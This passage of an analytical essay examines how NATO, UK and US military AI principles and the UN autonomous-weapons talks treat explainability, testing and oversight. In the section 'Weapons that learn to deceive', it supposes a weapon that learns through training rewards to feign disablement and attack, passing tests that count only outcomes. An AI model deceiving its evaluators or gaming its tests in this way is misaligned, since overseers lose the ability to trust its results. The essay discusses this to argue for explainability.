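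When NATO revised its strategy in July 2024, it kept the six principles by name but did not restate what they require, so the 2021 wording is still the one to read. The main addition was a plan for shared testing, evaluation, verification and validation across the alliance, including facilities to determine whether an application can be used safely and in line with the principles. Only a summary of the revised strategy was public at the time (Breaking Defense, 2024). NATO's web page *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, still lists all six.

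### "Understanding" in the UK

Britain's version is the most detailed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five principles. The third, "understanding", requires "relevant individuals" to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and requires designers to build in ways to make this possible. Because the principle covers outputs, it comes closer than the American one to requiring reasons for a particular result.

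The 2022 policy also partly explains what "appropriately" means, a word all three organisations use in some form. How much someone needs to know about a system depends on what their role requires them to understand to act ethically. An analyst might need to know that the software confuses pipes with launch tubes, while a commander might need to know how often it is wrong and when not to use it. For systems that are hard to explain fully, the ministry must be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people formally responsible for the system.

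Under this arrangement, the people who must be satisfied belong to the organisation that wants to use the system, much as the bank would at first judge what is "feasible and useful" under the OECD's text. One difference is that an officer who accepts a poorly understood system can be held to account if it fails, and so has a reason to ask hard questions. That reason may not be strong enough when a unit urgently needs the system.

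Under the policy, understanding "must also reach beyond the MOD", to suppliers, allied forces and civilians. The ministry considers absolute transparency about each system neither desirable nor practicable, but says it should be as open as national security allows about what its systems do, how it intends to use them and how it ensures good results. This is general information, similar to what the OECD's clause on capabilities and limitations covers. The lorry's owner might learn that Britain uses software to search for launchers, but not why the software picked out that lorry.

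The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turns the policy into instructions. In this directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, and "should" marks good practice that staff ought to apply as far as possible. This distinction is important in the paragraphs on understanding.

Paragraph 59 describes understanding as the product of transparency and explainability, so an analyst needs both. Thousands of pages of documentation could make the launcher software transparent, but an analyst might not understand any of it. A screen that highlights the suspicious part of an image may be easy to follow, but an analyst who doesn't know that the developers trained the software only on desert footage could misjudge what it shows. In paragraph 60, the ministry accepts that staff may be unable to explain an individual decision and relies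 heavily on testing, a position the next section examines.

Paragraph 61 requires people to understand the system well enough to develop and use it responsibly. Teams must identify the groups that interact with a system or its development and work out what each needs to know. A footnote gives designers, operators, end users, regulators, civilians and allied forces as examples. Civilians can therefore be among these groups, but only if they "interact with" the system. That condition probably covers the recruit who filled in an online form, but not the lorry's owner, whom a drone filmed from several kilometres away.

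Explanations should suit each group's needs, since not everyone has to know every aspect of the design (paragraph 62). Teams should give each group the means to reach the right level of understanding throughout the system's life, and people should know that a system contains AI so that they can watch for the risks (paragraph 63).

Under paragraph 64, teams must take security, privacy and intellectual property into account when they give people insight into a system. If there are "well-founded reasons" for not providing full visibility, they should find other ways for people to reach a sufficient understanding. Suppose a supplier won't reveal how it trained the launcher software, or an ally supplied training images that the analyst isn't cleared to see. The team should still find another way to help the analyst understand the software.

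The paragraph doesn't list any alternatives, but other parts of JSP 936 suggest several. Along with each model, teams must provide information about its assumptions and known weaknesses, which need not reveal the training data. Models should give measures of uncertainty that their users can understand. Training should include unusual cases that put people and the system under strain. Where AI advises an operator, the team should identify other sources of the same information. With a second source, such as a radar image, the analyst could check the lorry without knowing anything more about the software.

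The EU's expert group also asked for substitute measures, but for black boxes that nobody can explain, whereas paragraph 64 covers cases in which someone could provide more information but has a good reason not to. In both cases, an organisation that invokes the exception is still expected to take other measures, but paragraph 64 doesn't specify who decides whether a reason is well founded.

Paragraph 65 adds that teams should understand how an AI system behaves in combination with others. Suppose the launcher software marks the lorry with 60% confidence and passes the mark to a second program, which ranks targets and treats every mark as certain. An analyst could understand each program on its own and still not realise that the ranking doesn't reflect the uncertainty in the original mark.

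These paragraphs use "must" for identifying the groups, analysing their needs, and taking security and intellectual property into account. They use only "should" for suiting explanations to their recipients, providing the means of understanding, and finding alternatives to full visibility. A team could therefore complete every compulsory step and still leave the analyst with a poor understanding of the software. That would be hard to reconcile with the principle itself, which says that relevant individuals must "appropriately" understand the system, although that word leaves room for argument.

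The rules on notice are firmer. Staff must label digital systems that contain AI and any documents or images to which AI contributed. The ministry followed this rule in the directive's foreword, with a note that people and AI produced it together. A technical annex to official statistics should disclose the use of AI, so some of these notices reach the public.

The directive also calls for "context appropriate interpretability", which it describes as transparency, suitable explanations of outputs and understandable measures of uncertainty. This is close to NIST's use of "interpretability" and doesn't require anyone to follow the computation inside the model.

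People affected by a system are more prominent in another British principle, "human-centricity". Teams must identify all of them, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess what the system could do to them. The ministry must therefore consider the lorry owner's interests in advance, but it need not explain anything to the owner afterwards. The directive does require clearly signposted ways to seek redress where AI may affect human well-being. The details are in an internal policy that the directive's public version doesn't name, so an outsider cannot tell from that version who may complain or what they would learn.

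### The intelligence agencies' version

The US intelligence agencies published their own principles, which do mention the public. Under the heading "Transparent and Accountable", *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* promises appropriate transparency "to the public and our customers" about the agencies' AI methods, applications and uses. The customers are the officials and commanders who receive intelligence. The promise is limited by security, technology and what law and policy allow the agencies to release.

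A more detailed accompanying guide for staff, the US Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), says that users, overseers and, "as appropriate", the public should be able to understand how and why a system produced its outputs. Agencies should therefore choose explainable methods "to the extent practicable". This is a clearer request for reasons than anything in the American or NATO defence principles. The guide's justification is that AI can achieve the expected result using inappropriate criteria, as the X-ray network did when it relied on the word "portable".

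The guide presents the requirement to staff as a set of questions. One is how they would respond if a customer asked, "How do you know this?" They should be able to describe the data and tools behind the output and how they assessed its accuracy. Other questions cover how they marked the output as coming from AI, how they independently verified it, and whether they explained that machines may make different errors from people. An analyst who could answer all of these about the lorry would have given the commander a lot of useful information. The answers might still not include what in the image led the software to its conclusion, so whether they are enough depends largely on how much explainability the purpose requires.

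The public's place in these documents is weaker than it first appears. Three limits apply to the promise of transparency, and the phrase "as appropriate" lets an agency decide that the public need not understand a given output. The guide is explicitly not a checklist, and some of its concepts may not apply in every case. But an agency that says nothing about its AI has still departed from a published commitment, and critics can point that out.

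| | US "traceable", 2020 | NATO "explainability and traceability", 2021 | UK "understanding", 2022 and 2024 | US intelligence agencies, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | Relevant personnel | Not stated | Relevant individuals; general information for civilians and the public | Customers, users, overseers and the public |
| What it contains | Technology, development, operational methods, data sources, documentation | Not stated beyond review methodologies, sources and procedures | Whatever each role needs about systems and outputs | Methods and uses; how and why outputs arose |
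| What triggers it | Development and deployment | Development and possible deployment | Interaction with the system or its development | Use of AI by an agency |
| What softens it | "Appropriate" | "Appropriately" | "Appropriately"; security, privacy and intellectual property | "Appropriate"; "to the extent practicable"; security and releasability |
| Where testing comes in | Under a separate principle | Within this principle and a separate one | Within this principle and a separate one | In a separate part of the guide and in a question about verifying results |

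The four defence texts are meant to help staff use a system properly and help the organisation establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. None of them has anything like the OECD's clause for people who want to challenge an output.

### Whether defence gives up transparency

Some scholars of autonomous weapons describe the change with four definitions, which separate publishing information from understanding it.

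| Term | Definition | In the lorry case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict transparency | Someone makes information about a process public | The ministry announces that it uses software to find launchers |
| Traceability | People can connect particular outputs with particular inputs | Hiding the pipes in the image lowers the launcher score from 0.9 to 0.2 |
| Explainability | The process is traceable, and people can express the connection in meaningful terms | "The software mistook the pipes for a launch tube" |
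| Full transparency | The process is explainable, and the information about it is public | The ministry publishes that explanation |

Under these definitions, a process can't be explainable unless it is traceable, and it can't be fully transparent unless it is explainable. Strict transparency requires neither traceability nor explainability, because a ministry could publish everything it knows about a black-box system, including the fact that nobody can explain it. Some systems are explainable but not transparent, because staff have a good explanation and keep it secret.

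Traceability doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Hiding the pipes changed the score, but it may also have hidden their long shadow, and the software might have been responding to the shadow. The sentence about the launch tube would then be meaningful and plausible but wrong. The definitions don't include a test of faithfulness, so an organisation that adopted them would have to add one.

On this account, defence organisations can't promise strict transparency because they work with classified information, so the American and NATO principles replace it with traceability and explainability. This is largely right about publication, since neither the American "traceable" principle nor NATO's equivalent commits anyone to publishing anything, and neither organisation has a principle headed "transparency".

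It is less accurate about the wording. The American principle calls for transparent methodologies, NATO wants applications to be transparent, and Directive 3000.09 requires technologies that are transparent to relevant personnel. The idea of transparency remains, but the audience has changed. In the strict sense, transparency means openness to the public, so anyone who uses only that definition will miss the duty to make a system transparent to the people who operate it.

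The account also overstates what has replaced publication. The scholars use "traceability" to mean connecting an output to an input. The American principle is mainly about records and staff knowledge, and the department could satisfy much of it without knowing which part of the image produced the score. NATO uses "traceability" in its heading but does not define it. JSP 936 mostly uses the word in an engineering sense, to mean the ability to follow each requirement to the code that implements it and back. The ministry observes that machine learning often breaks this chain, because no line of code corresponds to "recognise a launcher". Teams must then show that the training method and the data together meet the intention behind the requirement.

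The British policy and the intelligence agencies' principles fit the account least well, because both promise the public some transparency, with exceptions for security. Britain's commitment covers purposes and processes, and the agencies' covers methods and uses. These partial commitments contradict the idea that secrecy makes any public commitment impossible.

There is good reason not to publish how the launcher software works, because an enemy who knew what it responds to could disguise real launchers or load lorries with pipes as decoys. But this reason doesn't apply to everything the principles cover. Telling a rejected recruit that a medical answer lowered their score would rarely help an enemy, and the army could do so privately. The American text uses one principle for both weapons and office software, so limits on disclosure that suit weapons also apply where the case for secrecy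 is weakest. The "traceable" principle itself doesn't help the recruit, though general laws on privacy or employment may, since the principles don't override them.

### The US strategy of January 2026

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense), issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. It is a six-page memorandum about adopting AI faster. It has one paragraph on responsible AI, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

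The paragraph bars the department from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and requires it to use models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Neither instruction concerns whether anyone understands a system, and a model could answer every benchmark question truthfully while remaining opaque.

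The memorandum doesn't mention explainability or traceability. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported that the memorandum never mentions ethical use and described the department's AI ethics principles as conspicuously absent. But Hegseth did not rescind the 2020 principles. He ordered officials to make sure all existing AI guidance is consistent with the memorandum, so they have to work out what, if anything, has to change.

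The wording of the "traceable" principle conflicts little with the new paragraph, since permission to use a system for any lawful purpose doesn't stop an analyst from understanding it. The strategy's timetable makes the principle harder to meet, because Hegseth wants the department to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves the relevant personnel little time to understand a new model, and its maker may not have disclosed the data sources that the principle requires to be transparent and auditable. The memorandum says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

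A new board can also waive requirements that don't come from statute, presumably including the 2020 principles, which are department policy. Hegseth called for the elimination of "blockers" to data sharing, testing, certification and several other things. It's unclear whether this means removing whatever delays the tests or treating the tests themselves as a delay. The second reading would be a serious matter for a system that staff can't explain, because tests would provide much of their evidence about how it behaves.

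The principles still have some support elsewhere in the department's rules. According to Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a technology supplier's summary, the 2023 directive requires weapons with AI to be designed and used in line with the principles. The January memorandum doesn't rescind that directive. According to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, congressional auditors reported in October 2026 that AI projects did not always follow the department's guidelines, so the guidelines still served as a standard for criticism.

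That standard may change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced one from the Biden administration. The earlier memorandum emphasised human rights and privacy, and its accompanying framework prohibited certain uses of AI, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Under the new one, the military chain of command, not external regulators, is responsible for the use of AI, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Commanders would then be the most important people to receive an explanation.

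The June memorandum also requires the secretary of war to issue an updated directive on autonomy in weapons, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Its drafters will have to decide whether weapons must still be "explainable by relevant personnel", and it would be useful if they also specified who should receive the explanation.

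## Whether military AI must be explainable or only well tested

In paragraph 60 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision, even for people who know how its developers trained it. The ministry says, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems," which makes testing and evaluation critically important. Staff who can't explain any single output can still learn how risky the system is overall and judge whether its benefits justify that risk.

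The ministry could therefore deploy the launcher software from the previous section even if nobody could explain why it marked a particular lorry, as long as tests had shown how often it wrongly marks lorries. Whether that is enough depends on what tests can show.

### What testing can establish

Suppose testers show the software 1,000 images of ordinary lorries and it marks none of them as launchers. The true rate of false marks, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no false marks in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of roughly

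p = 3 / n

If a system makes no errors on 1,000 test images, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.3%, so an army that scans 10,000 lorries a day might still wrongly mark 30 of them. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the testers would need about 300,000 images without an error.

The limit also holds only if the test images resemble those the software will process in use. Suppose larger tests establish that it finds 95% of launchers and wrongly marks 1% of other vehicles. If half the vehicles in the test images are launchers, about 99% of its marks are correct. Over a city where 10 vehicles in 10,000 are launchers, software with the same error rates would correctly mark nine or ten and wrongly mark about 100, so only about 9% of its marks would be correct.

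JSP 936 has fairly demanding rules about testing. Teams must define the conditions for which they designed a system, known as its operational design domain, and test it throughout that domain, including at the boundaries and in realistic unusual cases. They must also show that it behaves safely on inputs from outside the domain. They must keep separate data for an independent team to verify the model's performance. After retraining a model, they must test its old abilities as well as its new ones, because a model can get worse at something it used to do well. Once the system is in use, staff must keep checking how well it performs and whether its surroundings still match the domain.

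The ministry says nobody can guarantee that AI will be free of errors even inside its domain, and that teams probably can't identify every possible input outside it. For example, they may not have thought of a lorry carrying drainpipes. The cover note also calls many of the directive's requirements an "ideal end state", because the tools for meeting them are still being developed.

Weapons with many components are harder to test. Conn (2025) points out that an error in one component of an autonomous weapon can set off errors in others, and that complexity increases with the number of components. The states of ten components with five possible states each can be combined in almost ten million ways, so testers can try only a small fraction.

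An error rate doesn't reveal the cause of an error either, but a more specific test might. Testers who suspect the drainpipes can photograph the same lorry with and without them, and then at midday, when the pipes' shadow is shorter. Some explanation methods also change an input and run the model again, so testing and explaining overlap more than paragraph 60 suggests. But the testers need a suspicion first. An explanation can supply one, for instance by highlighting the shadow when everyone had assumed that the software was responding to the lorry.

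### The case for allowing black boxes

The scholars who proposed the four definitions in the previous section go further than the ministry. They read NATO's phrase "appropriately understandable" as leaving room for some algorithms that need not be understandable at all, and they want the guidelines to allow this. They accept that explanations are desirable, but give three reasons not to make them a condition for using a weapon: accuracy, secrecy and trust.

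The argument from accuracy is that explainable models may make more mistakes. Autonomous weapons often depend on deep neural networks, for example to recognise objects, and nobody can fully explain how these networks reach their decisions. A simpler model might miss more launchers and mark more civilian lorries as targets, and those mistakes would kill people. The scholars regard the benefit of an explanation as merely conceptual, since it helps people understand an error only after it happens. They add that the harm from lower accuracy could compound, because an army that does badly in one operation gives the enemy an advantage in the next.

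Limiting armies to interpretable models may well reduce accuracy. The evidence that such models can match the accuracy of other models is strongest for tables of data such as credit records, not for drone footage. But a post-hoc explanation does not change the model, so it takes computing time without reducing accuracy.

Explanations are also useful before anything has gone wrong. If one highlights the shadows in the launcher images, the developers can check whether the software really relies on them and add suitable training images before it goes into service. People can catch faults this way that a test with similar images would have missed, such as the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable". An explanation after a mistaken strike also has practical value if it prevents another. It has to be correct, though, because an unfaithful explanation could lead the developers to look for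 the wrong fault.

The argument from secrecy is that explanations reveal how a weapon works. Many defences against attempts to fool an AI system work only while the enemy doesn't know about them. Spies may steal any analyses an army produces of its weapon's inner workings, so the scholars suggest it may be safer never to produce them.

Cryptographers generally assume the opposite. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The scholars mention the principle but think military technology can require more secrecy. Even so, an enemy can often find a weakness without any explanation, for instance by experimenting on a captured drone or a similar public model. If an army has chosen not to study its own software, the enemy may be the first to discover that a few pipes can fool it.

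The argument from secrecy would also count against testing. A report that the software mistakes pipes for launch tubes is just as useful to an enemy as an explanation of why it does so, yet the scholars want black boxes tested thoroughly. Armies classify sensitive test reports, and they could do the same with explanations. JSP 936 already takes this approach to models, requiring any model built with classified data to be classified at least as highly as the data.

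Finally, the scholars argue that people come to trust a system that keeps producing accurate results, whether or not they can explain it. Radiologists, for example, rely on systems they can't explain. An analyst who has seen the launcher software give hundreds of correct marks will probably trust it more than an outside researcher would.

That is a fair description of how trust develops, but the trust may be misplaced. A system's good record in the desert is weak evidence of how it will perform in a city, and after hundreds of correct marks the analyst may stop looking closely at the images. The record may also be unreliable if nobody examines the wreckage to see what the missile hit. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore wants training to help users calibrate their trust, so that they trust a system more in conditions where it performs well and less elsewhere. Explanations don't reliably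 reduce over-reliance, since they made it worse in some of the experiments described in the fourth section.

### Weapons that learn to deceive

The same scholars make an exception to their own argument. A weapon that plans its own actions might learn to deceive, because training rewards whatever works and deception often works. The law of war allows ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false radio messages, but it prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming the law's protection, for instance by pretending to surrender.

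Suppose a ground robot learns in simulations that it destroys more targets if it lies still as though disabled and attacks whatever approaches. On the scholars' reading of the law, this tactic would be a lawful ruse against another robot but could be perfidy against soldiers. A test that counts only survival and destroyed targets would score the robot highly in both cases.

To the scholars, therefore, ensuring that such a weapon stays within the law seems to require understanding and explaining how it arrives at its strategies. Testers could look for feigned damage once they had thought of it, but they couldn't list every trick a system might invent. This seems to me a problem for their wider position too, because the launcher software, which doesn't plan anything, can also get good test results in a way nobody would have approved.

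### Who benefits from an explanation

DARPA ran a research programme called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its teams built explanations for people who analyse large amounts of data or supervise autonomous systems, and tested the explanations on users. In a 2021 retrospective, DARPA's researchers reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations could improve users' performance only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make users do worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases.

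That is encouraging for cases like the lorry, which was unusual and which the software got wrong. It is also consistent with the very small average benefit in Haag's review of civilian experiments. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and explanations help people catch a fifth of those errors, overall accuracy rises by only one percentage point. That gain could matter a great deal in a targeting system. But DARPA's teams recruited many of their participants online, so the results are a weak guide to how analysts would perform under the pressure of combat.

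The philosopher Nathan Wood argued in 2024 that enthusiasm for explainability in military AI has gone too far. He says many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and most of the others use fairly simple AI that is easy to explain. When a system is opaque, he thinks explanations mainly help its designers and the people who trace its faults, and are much less relevant to those who use it in the field. He thinks good teamwork between people and machines matters more, and that explanations might even undermine it by making a system seem less likely to err.

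Wood's division of labour fits much of the evidence. A developer can spend a week finding out why the software responds to shadows, while an analyst may have only a few minutes. His argument is less persuasive when the analyst has time to look again. With an explanation such as "the software responded to the long tube on the back", the analyst knows where to look, even if it doesn't settle what the tube is.

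Other writers object to black boxes in weapons because they doubt that using an opaque algorithm to select whom to kill can be compatible with human dignity. One could reply that a weapon that spared more civilians than human soldiers do would serve humanity better, even if no one could explain it. More testing won't settle this disagreement, because the writers concerned about dignity would object even if the weapon never hit the wrong target.

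### What a commander has to justify

The law of armed conflict requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must take precautions to avoid or reduce harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Others may later judge whether the decision was reasonable given the information the decision-makers had at the time.

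A commander therefore has to justify the decision to attack but doesn't have to justify the software's computation. Commanders have long relied on radar without being able to explain its circuits. But they need to know how reliable a result is in the circumstances. In the city example, only about 9% of the software's marks were correct, so a commander who treated a mark alone as proof would be acting unreasonably.

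Suppose the analyst checks every mark against a radar image that would confirm 90% of launchers but also 5% of ordinary vehicles. Of the roughly 9.5 launchers and 100 ordinary vehicles that the software marked, about 8.6 launchers and 5 ordinary vehicles would remain. The share of correct marks would rise from about 9% to about 63%, but more than one in three of the remaining marks would still be wrong.

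This calculation assumes that the radar and the software make independent mistakes. If metal drainpipes fool both, the radar check adds much less than it seems to. A table of each system's error rates wouldn't reveal this, but an explanation that both respond to long tubes would suggest it. Testers could also discover it by running the two together on lorries loaded with pipes. The law doesn't specify whether the commander needs an explanation or a joint test, so explainability is one way to support a lawful decision, not a separate legal condition.

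### What a weapons review needs to know

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Reviewers have to work out whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a particular military target and limit its effects. They can learn much of this from tests, if the tests match the intended use. If the software has passed tests only in the desert, they could approve it for deserts and require more evidence for cities.

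The review takes place before anyone uses the weapon, so the reviewers have no particular strike to explain. They might still want to know what the software responds to, to help them judge whether its test results are likely to hold elsewhere. Developers can also change the software after the review. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Britain wanted a new review whenever a change has a "material impact" on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Retraining could easily qualify, and without some understanding of the model, the reviewers would have to rely on testing it again.

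Reviewers may even struggle to determine what the weapon consists of. For the UN group that held the meeting, a lethal autonomous weapon is any combination of weaponry and other technology, "operating together", that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without an operator stepping in. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors, software and weapons, different parts may perform these tasks at different times. It may be impossible to know the combination in advance, and a sensor might need a review just because it could contribute to an attack. Testing one fixed combination would then provide limited evidence about the others.

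### The UN text on autonomous weapons

The UN group of government experts met in Geneva from 2024 to 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its task was to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Explainability and traceability appeared in some drafts but not others.

Early in 2025, Article 36 (2025), a campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews, listed "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" among the draft's core elements. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that follows the talks, reported complaints that the draft of 18 December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lacked previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted all four terms restored, arguing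 that people need them to understand a weapon's effects adequately.

They returned in the draft report that the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists as circulated on 7 July 2026. Paragraph 39(c) of that draft set requirements for all four, according to the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC links the paragraph to a ban on using autonomous weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It says the two provisions together put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

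The need for predictability is much clearer than the need for explainability. An army can't direct a weapon at a military target if it can't predict where the weapon will strike, but it might be able to predict the effects of a well-tested black box fairly well. Explainability becomes more important when the tests don't cover the conditions in which the army wants to use the weapon.

Governments argued about the terms again at the group's final session, from 31 August to 4 September. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with the law. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", which would have brought the wording closer to the defence principles in the previous section.

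Britain said that none of the three terms has a distinct legal meaning. It suggested dropping "traceable", which it took to mean that a system's history, data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed, not that a weapon can be traced back to an accountable decision-maker. It also wanted a system's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using it. This would have settled who receives the explanation, which the American directive on autonomous weapons leaves open. Asking for explainable outputs is somewhat inconsistent with JSP 936, in which the British defence ministry accepts that individual outputs may be impossible to explain.

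Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed putting the substance of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability where each would apply instead of listing the terms together. Its speaker saw predictability reflected in the draft's ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, reliability in the provisions on testing and bias, and explainability in the provisions on understanding a weapon's expected effects and limitations. The rest of the draft covered traceability least, so the speaker suggested adding a sentence saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that let them review how a weapon functioned.

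The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes it as heavily watered down. The July draft is therefore good evidence that explainability and traceability were serious proposals, but not that every government accepted them.

Even the agreed wording may have little legal effect of its own. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, also said that each state should review weapons according to its own obligations, and that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. Without that material, another government could hardly check a claim that a weapon is explainable.

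In November 2026 the treaty's members met to decide what to do with the report. Løvold recounts that most governments had wanted to negotiate a binding agreement, but Russia wouldn't accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

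A government could adopt the Utrecht proposal on logs without waiting for a treaty. Keeping logs doesn't require anyone to understand the model. If the army had recorded the image, the software's version and score, and the analyst's response, investigators could rerun that version on the image with the drainpipes removed. They could also find out whether the analyst had looked at the image long enough to notice the drainpipes.

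## Who checks military AI when the public cannot

The lorry's owner has no right to see the logs of the mistaken strike, so someone with access has to read them on the owner's behalf. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the American law professor Ashley Deeks asks who can do this when the software is opaque and the institution using it is secret.

### Deeks's double black box

Deeks describes two black boxes, one inside the other. The outer box is the national security agencies, which classify much of their work. Legislators depend on these agencies for information, and US courts largely defer to them. The inner box is the AI, because even programmers generally can't tell why a system reached its recommendation.

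In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, an article that previews the book, Deeks argues that AI makes overseers' existing problems worse. Overseers want to know whether officials acted lawfully and effectively, who is to blame for mistakes, and how officials justify their actions. After the strike on the lorry, they would also have to ask whether it was lawful to rely on the software, how good its marks were, and whether the developer, the tester or the analyst was at fault. Officials could already refuse to justify a decision because it was secret, and now they can also say that nobody can explain it.

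*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, describes some practical effects. Government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know that AI contributed to an intelligence report or a failed operation, so they can't tell which incidents to investigate. A person refused a loan has much the same problem if they don't know that the bank used a model.

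Deeks thinks secrecy can make well-meaning officials sloppy and prone to groupthink, and that outsiders with different priorities help correct this.

*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports a lecture by Deeks, most of whose proposals adapt existing checks. Congress could pass a law on high-risk national-security AI, modelled on the one for covert action. The president would have to approve high-risk uses, the executive would have to report its use of AI to Congress, and a joint committee with permanent staff would build up expertise. Deeks would also ban AI from nuclear command and control, create an expert board with access to classified information, and have the military explain publicly why it uses AI and how it keeps that use lawful. Allies, technology companies and state governments could add some pressure.

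Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, supports more reporting but doubts that the covert-action model fits. A covert operation is a distinct event that a president can approve and Congress can hear about. Software that searches drone footage may run all day and mark thousands of items, so the law would have to define which of them Congress should know about. Patel also asks whether legislators and their staff could evaluate the information, and thinks the military's public explanations might be boilerplate.

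Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* describes broader doubts that other reviewers raised at a panel in September 2025. Martin Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown, questioned whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. An informant's judgement is also opaque, but one informant's mistake usually affects one case, while a fault in the launcher software could affect every lorry carrying pipes.

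Lederman also said that intelligence staff now had to give the president the intelligence he wanted or be fired. This is a more serious problem for Deeks, because several of her proposals depend on lawyers and officials inside the executive. She had also become more pessimistic about technology companies, which seemed less interested in ethics than when she started the book. She accepts that each check she lists is partial, and her case depends on using many of them together.

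### What each check can see, compel and publish

Britain and the United States already have substitutes for public disclosure. Some are inside their defence organisations, such as ethics officers, test teams and inspectors. Others are outside, including the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US executive for Congress.

| Check | What it sees | What it can compel | What it may publish |
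|---|---|---|---|
| UK Responsible AI Senior Officers | Their own organisation's AI projects and the evidence behind them | Better processes within that organisation | A summary, through the ministry |
| UK AI Ethics Advisory Panel | Drafts and case studies the ministry chooses to share | Nothing | Minutes, through the ministry |
| Independent testers | The system and separate test data | Usually nothing; whoever owns the risk decides what to do about the results | What the defence organisation releases |
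| US defence inspector general | The department's records and staff | A response to its recommendations, but not their adoption | Reports with secret parts removed |
| GAO | Documents and officials' answers | Nothing directly; it can ask Congress to act | Public reports, without classified details |
| Legislators cleared to see secrets | What officials report and what hearings uncover | Testimony, documents and conditions on funding | Little of the classified material |
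| Courts sitting in private | Evidence relevant to the case before them | Disclosure to the judge, and a remedy | Rulings, often with parts removed |
| NATO's review board | Self-assessments of NATO's own projects and what allies share | Nothing from allies | Standards and guidance |

Few bodies can both change a military AI project and speak freely about it. GAO can tell the public that a project ignored its guidance but can't stop the project, while a minister can stop a project without telling anyone why.

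### Britain's officers and panel

After the UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, 17 organisations, from the Army to the Hydrographic Office, each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers make sure their organisation has suitable rules, training and ways to report problems, and they submit an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. They don't test or certify systems, so an officer could confirm that the launcher software had gone through the right process without knowing how often it mistakes pipes for launch tubes.

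The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the officers' statements. It describes the ministry's work on responsible AI as being at a "formative stage" and a shortage of qualified staff as the most significant challenge across all the statements. It also concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but that is hard to be sure of when organisations lack people qualified to judge, and outsiders can't check it. The summary doesn't name any system, give the number of projects or describe a case in which an officer stopped one. It ends by referring to the report's recommendations, but the published text doesn't list them.

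Project teams get more detailed guidance from Part 2 of JSP 936. The general public can't currently obtain it, according to *Supporting Resources*, one of a set of online training cards developed with the ministry's research laboratory. Another card, *The UK's AI Principles*, reproduces some of Part 2. Teams start with five questions, including who might be affected and how the system might fail, and then give the project a risk rating. A team or business unit can manage a minor or moderate risk itself, but ministers or senior defence officials review a critical one.

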